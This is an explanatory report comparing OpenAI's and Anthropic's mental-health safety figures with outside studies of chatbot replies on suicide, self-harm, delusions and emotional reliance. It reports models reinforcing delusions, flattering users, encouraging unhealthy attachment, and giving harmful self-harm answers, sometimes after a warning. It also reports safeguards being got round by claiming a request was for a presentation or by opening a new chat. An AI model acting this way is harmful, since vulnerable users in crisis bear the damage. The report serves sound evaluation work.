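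The results for psychosis and emotional reliance are less encouraging. This table compares live failures per 100,000 replies with failures on the dynamic tests in the GPT-5.4 card:

| Area | Live, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live, GPT-5.4 | Dynamic test, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4.5% → 2.3% |
| Psychosis and mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 2.5% → 1.5% |
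| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 4.7% → 1.5% |

GPT-5.4 did better on all three dynamic tests, but its failure rate in real conversations fell only for self-harm. The rate for psychosis and mania rose, though so few cases were involved that the increase could be chance. Chance can't explain the increase for emotional reliance. Replies that encouraged an unhealthy attachment became about two and a half times as common in real conversations, even though they fell by about two-thirds on the dynamic test. The simulation also failed to predict this increase, and the forecast OpenAI published when it released the model was a 41% fall.

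Something other than the model may have caused the increase. The live figures for GPT-5.2 end in January 2026 and those for GPT-5.4 come from March, so the users may have changed. In between, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and some people who were attached to it may have moved to the Thinking models and had more emotionally intense conversations there. OpenAI may also have changed the instructions it gives the model in ChatGPT. No direct evidence supports either explanation. But if changes like these can more than double the rate of bad replies, a better test score does not guarantee that users receive fewer of them.

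All these live figures are for Thinking models. ChatGPT's default model, which handles most conversations, was an Instant model during this period, and OpenAI has not published comparable live rates for it. There are therefore no live figures to compare with the self-harm tests on which the Instant models scored worse than before in March and May.

### The model and the product around it

People in crisis use a product that includes several safeguards besides the model. ChatGPT can send a sensitive conversation to a different model, show crisis resources, and remind users to take a break. OpenAI says ChatGPT also connects people with someone they trust when needed, but the company gave no figures on how often this happens or whether it helps.

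These safeguards can protect users from a model that has become worse, but they can also mean that a real improvement in the model doesn't help users. Suppose a model answers 10 of every 100 crisis messages badly, and a separate safeguard catches the 8 most obvious failures, so 2 reach users. The developer then trains a new model that answers only 5 badly, which halves the failure rate in offline tests. If the 5 eliminated failures were all among the 8 that the safeguard caught, 2 bad replies would still reach users. The new model helps users only if it fixes failures that the safeguards miss.

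Safeguards also differ in whether they can prevent a bad reply. Sending the conversation to a better model can, but a banner with a crisis number only appears beside the reply, so a user could see a helpline number next to a message agreeing that life is not worth living.

In May 2026, OpenAI described a newer safeguard called safety summaries, meant to help ChatGPT recognize warning signs that are clear only across several conversations. For example, a user might say on Monday that he wants to die, then on Thursday ask a question that would seem harmless on its own. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the earlier conversation so that ChatGPT can connect the two. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern.

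OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on threats to other people when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. The 50% and 16% improvements within single long conversations came from updates to training and policies, because ChatGPT does not need notes within a single conversation. All of these figures come from internal tests that imitate high-risk situations, so they do not show how much the updates helped real users.

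OpenAI also assessed the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note might make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as a sign of danger or rely on a wrong account of what a suicidal user had said.

If OpenAI counts the notes among the product-level safeguards it leaves out of its standard tests, the Instant models' offline scores would not reflect them. In that case, ChatGPT could have become safer in spring 2026 even though its model's self-harm scores stayed flat. People using the same model through another company's app would not get that protection.

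### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

The most detailed public comparison of test results with real use is *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026). It covers a different kind of chatbot, Ash, which the company Slingshot AI built for mental health support. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot, and the others are at Northwestern University and New York University. They gave Ash four published safety tests and then examined 20,000 real conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December.

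In live use, Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot should recognize risk and offer crisis resources. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and shows a banner with crisis resources if it detects suicide or self-harm risk. The researchers ran the four tests on the chatbot alone but audited the whole system.

For the audit, a language model read every conversation four times and flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. The classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinical psychologists read the other 344 and found 80 with real risk. In 77 of these, the chatbot had offered crisis resources. The other three involved self-harm, not suicide, and the researchers considered them borderline. In one, the only sign was an abbreviation in the user's final message that could mean self-harm.

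The researchers concluded that failure rates were far higher on the tests than in real use. On the two tests that Ash found hardest, the reported failure rate for suicide and self-harm ranged from 0.4% to 11.27%, while the audit found failures in 0.015% of conversations. That gap is much less impressive once the rates have similar denominators:

| Three failures as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
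| The 800 conversations that the language model flagged | 0.38% |
| The 536 in which there was probably real risk | 0.56% |
| The 80 with real risk that the classifier had missed | 3.75% |

The figure in the third row is calculated as if all 456 conversations the classifier caught involved real risk. Of the figures in the table, it is the closest to a failure rate in crisis conversations, and it is within the range of the test results.

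The highest test figure is also a poor measure of failure. It is the share of 30 suicide-related questions that Ash answered directly, and some of these deserve a direct answer, such as how to help a friend who may be suicidal. Ash almost never directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous. The audit used a different definition of failure, under which a conversation passed if crisis resources appeared, whatever else the chatbot wrote. No clinician read the 456 conversations in which the classifier had shown its banner.

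The study still gives some support to OpenAI's view that hard tests exaggerate everyday failure rates. It also shows why a product may be safer than any one of its parts. One user had developed a private code of symbols and colors to describe self-harm and how close they were to it. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag it, but the chatbot understood it and offered crisis resources.

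Much of this may not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude. Slingshot trained Ash on therapy conversations, and people use it for emotional support, so a much larger share of its conversations involve risk and its system has far fewer unrelated messages to sift through. The audit did not cover delusions or mania. Slingshot also has a commercial interest in showing that its chatbot is safer in use than in tests, although the psychologists' review and the published numbers at each step make the study easier to check than most company figures.

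The audit also cannot show whether Ash improved. It found three failures in September and none in December, but the researchers had made the review less sensitive in between. In September, psychologists read conversations that the classifier had missed and the language model had flagged in at least one of its four readings. In December, they read only those flagged in at least three, which would tend to leave out borderline cases like the three from September.

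## Whether outside tests find the same improvement

Researchers and campaigners outside the companies have also compared older and newer chatbots. Most found a large improvement in responses to delusions, as OpenAI and Anthropic claim. Their results on suicide and self-harm are mixed, and one widely reported comparison found that GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o.

### The report that found GPT-5 worse

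The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, sent GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 (53%) and GPT-4o to 52 (43%), as Quinn reported in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of cases and GPT-4o in 9%.

Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* called it "official" that GPT-5 was the worse model, but 120 prompts can't establish that. If each model had answered its own random set of 120 prompts, chance would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time. Both models answered the same prompts, so the McNemar test is more appropriate. Under that test, the gap is significant only if the models' results differed on about 25 or fewer of the 120 prompts.

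The difference in how often the models invited users to continue is far too large to be chance, but it is harder to interpret. An offer of more help could lead the user further into danger if it follows a dangerous answer, but a clinician may want a good answer to end with a question that keeps a suicidal person talking.

CCDH published its report on 14 October 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). OpenAI had updated GPT-5 eleven days earlier, so CCDH probably tested the August version, and its result is weak evidence about the October one. The coverage does not make clear whether the researchers used the ChatGPT app or the API, a choice that made a large difference in another study.

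OpenAI and CCDH also disagree about what a safe answer is. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completion", in which the model gives the most helpful answer it can within safety limits. CCDH argued that this works less well than the earlier approach of refusing to answer, and asked EU regulators to step in. It found that GPT-5 often put a warning beside the dangerous details, and called such warnings a "token gesture". Some answers that CCDH counted as harmful could be acceptable under OpenAI's policy.

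Stamatis and colleagues, who audited the chatbot Ash, also put CCDH prompts to three of OpenAI's models. They used 30 prompts, ten each on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and substance abuse, and ran each 100 times through the API. A language model graded the answers. On self-harm and suicide, GPT-5 gave harmful answers 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. When the researchers followed up by claiming the request was for a presentation, the figures were 13%, 54% and 23%.

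Averaged over the three topics, GPT-5 gave harmful answers 20% of the time at first and 31% after the follow-up, far below CCDH's 53%. Different graders probably account for much of that gap. The comparison between models is more useful because the same grader scored all three models. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on every topic.

OpenAI's own results partly match the outside test's. In November 2025 the company reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than its predecessor on requests for self-harm instructions, and in its later tests GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.1. But Stamatis and colleagues left each model at its default reasoning effort in the outside test, so if OpenAI chose a lower default for GPT-5.1 than for GPT-5, part of the decline came from that setting.

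The same researchers asked 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. In the second-highest risk group, GPT-5 answered directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%, the same order as before. In the highest group, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never answered directly. GPT-5.1 did so 14% of the time, but nearly all of those answers were to one question, which shows how much a single question can affect a small test. Every model scored close to 100% on two other published tests, one of plainly unsafe requests and one of attempts to trick a model over several messages.

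Ash competes with ChatGPT for people seeking support, so the Slingshot researchers have a reason to make OpenAI's models look bad, but no obvious reason to favor GPT-5 over GPT-5.1.

### Noticing a crisis and holding back advice

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, suggest one way a newer model could be better at handling crises and still give more harmful answers. They compared GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small model of the GPT-5 generation. They ran each model five times through each of 14 scripted ten-message conversations, and an automated grader scored every reply from 1 to 10.

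The newer models recognized crises better, with average scores of 8.41 for GPT-4o, 8.93 for o4-mini and 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. The models differed most in the sixth and seventh replies, after the scripted user had become more attached to the chatbot or more distressed. GPT-4o could also miss a crisis earlier. In a scenario with a distressed 17-year-old who has a history of self-harm, its average fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

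But the newer models did worse at avoiding harmful advice. Scores fell from 9.70 for GPT-4o to 9.28 for GPT-5-mini, and from 9.68 to 7.64 in a scenario about panic attacks. GPT-5-mini would therefore do better on a test that mainly measures whether the model detects danger, and GPT-4o on one that counts risky information.

The grader belongs to a company that Michael Keeman founded, and nobody had yet checked its scores against clinicians' ratings. The study also doesn't cover the GPT-5 model that most ChatGPT users had. It is mainly useful for explaining why other studies might disagree.

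### Delusions in the API and in the app

Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages each. Typically, the user starts out lonely or curious, develops a delusion and then plans to act on it. Half the scripts state the delusion openly and half disguise it as a reasonable request. GPT-4o-mini graded each reply from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for agreeing with or building on it.

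GPT-4o averaged 1.08, o4-mini 0.81 and GPT-5 0.42. GPT-5 also suggested outside help 3.75 times per conversation out of a possible six, compared with 1.75 for GPT-4o. Even with only 16 conversations per model, the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is too large to be explained by chance. But GPT-5 still did poorly in a disguised scenario about a user who sees hidden connections and withdraws from other people, scoring 1.78, barely better than GPT-4o's 2.00.

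That paper is dated 17 September 2025, before OpenAI's October update. Its tests also used the standard GPT-5 in the API, not the separate chat model that OpenAI offers developers as a match for ChatGPT.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app, the way people use them, as well as through the API. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who is easily drawn into strange ideas. For the app tests, research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand and pasted the replies back. The researchers ran 14 opening prompts for 20 turns each with both models in both settings. Two research assistants scored each reply for good behaviors, such as pushing back, and bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion.

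In the app, GPT-5's average score for reinforcing delusions was 1.06, compared with 3.57 for GPT-4o. Its sycophancy score was 0.78, compared with 1.66 for GPT-4o. Both models referred users to outside help about equally often. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of the conversation, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when a user losing touch with reality would need that help more.

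The two models were much further apart in the API:

| Total score for bad behaviors | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| API | 12.70 | 1.95 |
| ChatGPT app | 7.40 | 2.26 |

ChatGPT's routing of sensitive messages to other models may explain some of this. OpenAI had started testing the routing by late September 2025, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reposted in Willison (2025). Some replies in the GPT-4o app tests may therefore have come from a newer model. If so, the app results understate how much GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o, although they still describe the replies users received.

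Kirgis and colleagues also provide the best outside evidence on the October update. Their prompts came from SpiralBench, a public test that the independent researcher Sam Paech had run on the chat version of GPT-5 in mid-August. They repeated the test through the same API endpoint in early October. In August, GPT-5's score for bad behaviors was about ten times its score for good ones, but by October that ratio had roughly reversed. According to OpenAI's documentation, this endpoint points to the GPT-5 version in use in ChatGPT at the time, so the change probably reflects the 3 October update.

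This result supports OpenAI's claim of a large gain on psychosis and mania between the August and October versions. It also weakens the objection that OpenAI's test was biased against the August model, because OpenAI did not pick these prompts from its own models' failures. But the comparison covers only 14 conversations per version, all graded by GPT-5. The prompts were also already public, so OpenAI could have trained on similar ones.

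### Replaying real conversations

Scripted users may not write like people who are losing touch with reality. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used transcripts from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers picked out 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, and had newer and older models write the next reply at each point. GPT-5.1 then judged whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviors linked to delusions.

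GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies, such as endorsing a false belief, 15.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. Replies that helped with harm fell from 6.7% to under 1%, and those that expressed romantic or similar attachment fell from 36.0% to 11.1%. In OpenAI's live data, GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy attachment more often than GPT-5.2 did. The two attachment findings could both be right because one compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o and the other compares it with GPT-5.2.

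The rate of delusional replies was 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo and rose by about 18 points with the newer GPT-4o before falling in later models. Sycophancy also rose and then fell, but GPT-5.4's rate of about 21% only matched GPT-4 Turbo's.

The study also shows the selection effect. The researchers had chosen passages in which the chatbot behaved badly, and about 64% of the original replies came from GPT-4o. In the original transcripts, 86.2% of replies were delusional, compared with 50.3% when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same passages. Some of that drop may be due to ChatGPT's system prompt and memory, which the rerun lacked, but the researchers expected a drop because they had selected harmful conversations. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies was about 71 percentage points lower than the rate in the original transcripts and about 35 points lower than the rate in the rerun.

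Even the rerun could be somewhat unfair to GPT-4o. But GPT-4.1, which supplied few or none of the replies the researchers could label, also scored about 50%. So the high rate probably reflects a real weakness in OpenAI's models of that period.

Adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, longer histories were also associated with more delusional replies. OpenAI's problem with long conversations apparently persisted in that model.

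OpenAI and Google helped fund the study, but the researchers still reported high failure rates for both companies' models. They released their code so that others can check their work.

### How soon a model recognizes psychosis

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, looked at timing. They wrote 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a stressed and isolated user who moves from odd experiences to psychotic beliefs, some of them about the AI itself. They sent the same messages to 15 models, mostly in late 2025. Four psychology students rated each reply, and the researchers recorded the day on which each model first treated the messages as a possible mental health problem:

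| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: day 22 | GPT-5.1 Instant: day 7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: day 21 | Claude Opus 4.5: day 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: never | Claude Sonnet 4.5: day 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3.5: day 22 | Claude Haiku 4.5: day 3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: never | Gemini 3.1 Pro: day 26 |

This is the clearest outside support for Anthropic's claim that its 4.5 models encourage delusions less than earlier ones. Within a week, all three 4.5 models also began advising the user to take a break from the chatbot, and they kept doing so on most days.

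GPT-5.1's result is harder to judge. It detected the problem about two weeks earlier than GPT-4o, but neither its Instant nor its Thinking version ever advised the user to step away from the chatbot, which GPT-4o did once, on day 28. Instead, GPT-5.1 offered itself as a supportive companion. The researchers count this as a failure to protect the user, particularly one whose delusions involve the AI. Others might prefer it to Haiku 4.5's response, which recommended disengaging on day 3, when the user had described only mild symptoms. Sterna and colleagues called that advice premature.

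Each model had only one conversation, so a second run might give somewhat different days. This probably doesn't matter much for the gap between the Claude generations, which is large, but the difference between day 3 and day 6 means little.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested Claude's consumer apps in January and February 2026 with accounts posing as teenagers. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) called Claude's crisis response "strong and consistent". Claude offered crisis resources when testers signaled suicidal thoughts and held firm when they pushed back. But a tester who showed signs of suicidal thinking and was then refused information about harmful substances could get it by opening a new chat. Claude also sometimes warned against something dangerous and then gave instructions anyway, much as CCDH had found with GPT-5.

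The group had last reviewed Claude in August 2024. Its reviews describe behavior and assign risk levels but don't report failure rates, so they are weak evidence of how much Claude improved between reviews. They show a problem that most tests would miss, because scoring each conversation separately can't reveal what a model forgets between chats.

### Why the results differ

The table below lists the main comparisons. The last column shows whether each test included the GPT-5 version that OpenAI released on 3 October 2025.

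| Study | Older → newer model | Main result | Newer model did | October GPT-5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | GPT-4o → GPT-5 | Harmful answers: 43% → 53% | Worse, possibly by chance | Probably not |
| Stamatis and colleagues | GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | Harmful answers on self-harm: 12% → 44% | Worse | No |
| Stamatis and colleagues | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | Same measure: 44% → 29% | Better | No |
| Keeman and Keeman | GPT-4o → GPT-5-mini | Crisis detection: 8.41 → 9.20; advice safety: 9.70 → 9.28 | Better and worse | No |
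| Au Yeung and colleagues | GPT-4o → GPT-5 | Confirming delusions (0 to 2): 1.08 → 0.42 | Better | No |
| Kirgis and colleagues, app | GPT-4o → GPT-5 | Reinforcing delusions: 3.57 → 1.06 | Better | Probably |
| Kirgis and colleagues, API | GPT-5, August → October | Mostly bad behaviors → mostly good | Better | Probably |
| Moore and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo → GPT-4o | Delusional replies: 32% → 50% | Worse | No |
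| Moore and colleagues | GPT-4o → GPT-5.4 | Delusional replies: 50% → 16% | Better | No |
| Sterna and colleagues | GPT-4o → GPT-5.1 Instant | Recognized a problem: day 22 → day 7 | Better, but never advised a break | No |
| Sterna and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 → 4.5 | Recognized a problem: day 21 → day 5 | Better | – |

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests measured. Later models did better than GPT-4o in every comparison on delusions. The worse results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 come from single requests for risky information, which a model can answer badly even if it is good at noticing that someone is unwell. In Keeman and Keeman's study, one of these abilities improved while the other got worse.

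The length and style of the conversation also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best scores of the eight models in Au Yeung and colleagues' test, but in Sterna and colleagues' it never treated the user's messages as a mental health problem in 30 days. A developer could truthfully cite either result. The first test reaches open delusions and harmful plans within 12 messages and scores models higher for challenging them. The second builds up slowly and scores models higher for recognizing where the conversation is heading.

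The graders are another source of disagreement. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the two research assistants agreed only moderately on whether a behavior was present (kappa of about 0.42), but the models ranked in the same order whether either assistant or GPT-5 did the grading. Moore and colleagues' automated judge matched human ratings 78% of the time. Errors on that scale make exact percentages unreliable, but they are unlikely to turn a fall from 50% to 16% into a rise.

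### What outsiders can't test

Except for Stamatis and colleagues, outside researchers avoid one weakness of the companies' figures because they don't choose tests to suit their own product. But most of the outside studies used between one and 30 scripts or prompts, and repeating a prompt 100 times doesn't make it more representative. Even Moore and colleagues' much larger collection came from only 18 people, all of whom had been harmed, so it can't show how often a model fails users in general.

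The simulated users can also be unconvincing. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the user took GPT-5's advice to call a crisis line and then rode in an ambulance to the hospital, apparently typing to ChatGPT the whole way. GPT-5 went along with this. Only OpenAI and Anthropic can see how often such failures happen in live use, and no outside study can check the 65% to 80% reduction that OpenAI reported for real conversations.

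Independent tests on suicide risk over a whole conversation are also scarce. Bentley and colleagues came close, because their clinicians rated conversations that the same ten simulated users had with GPT-4o and GPT-5. But they were studying the reliability of the ratings, and 30 conversations per model could reveal only a large difference in safety.

Finally, outside tests lag behind the companies' releases. Kirgis and colleagues' paper came out in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Moore and colleagues published results for GPT-5.4 in August, the month GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT. None of these studies tested GPT-5.3 Instant or GPT-5.5 Instant, the models whose self-harm scores fell in OpenAI's own tests that spring, or any Claude model newer than Opus 4.7. For those releases, the companies' figures are still the main evidence.
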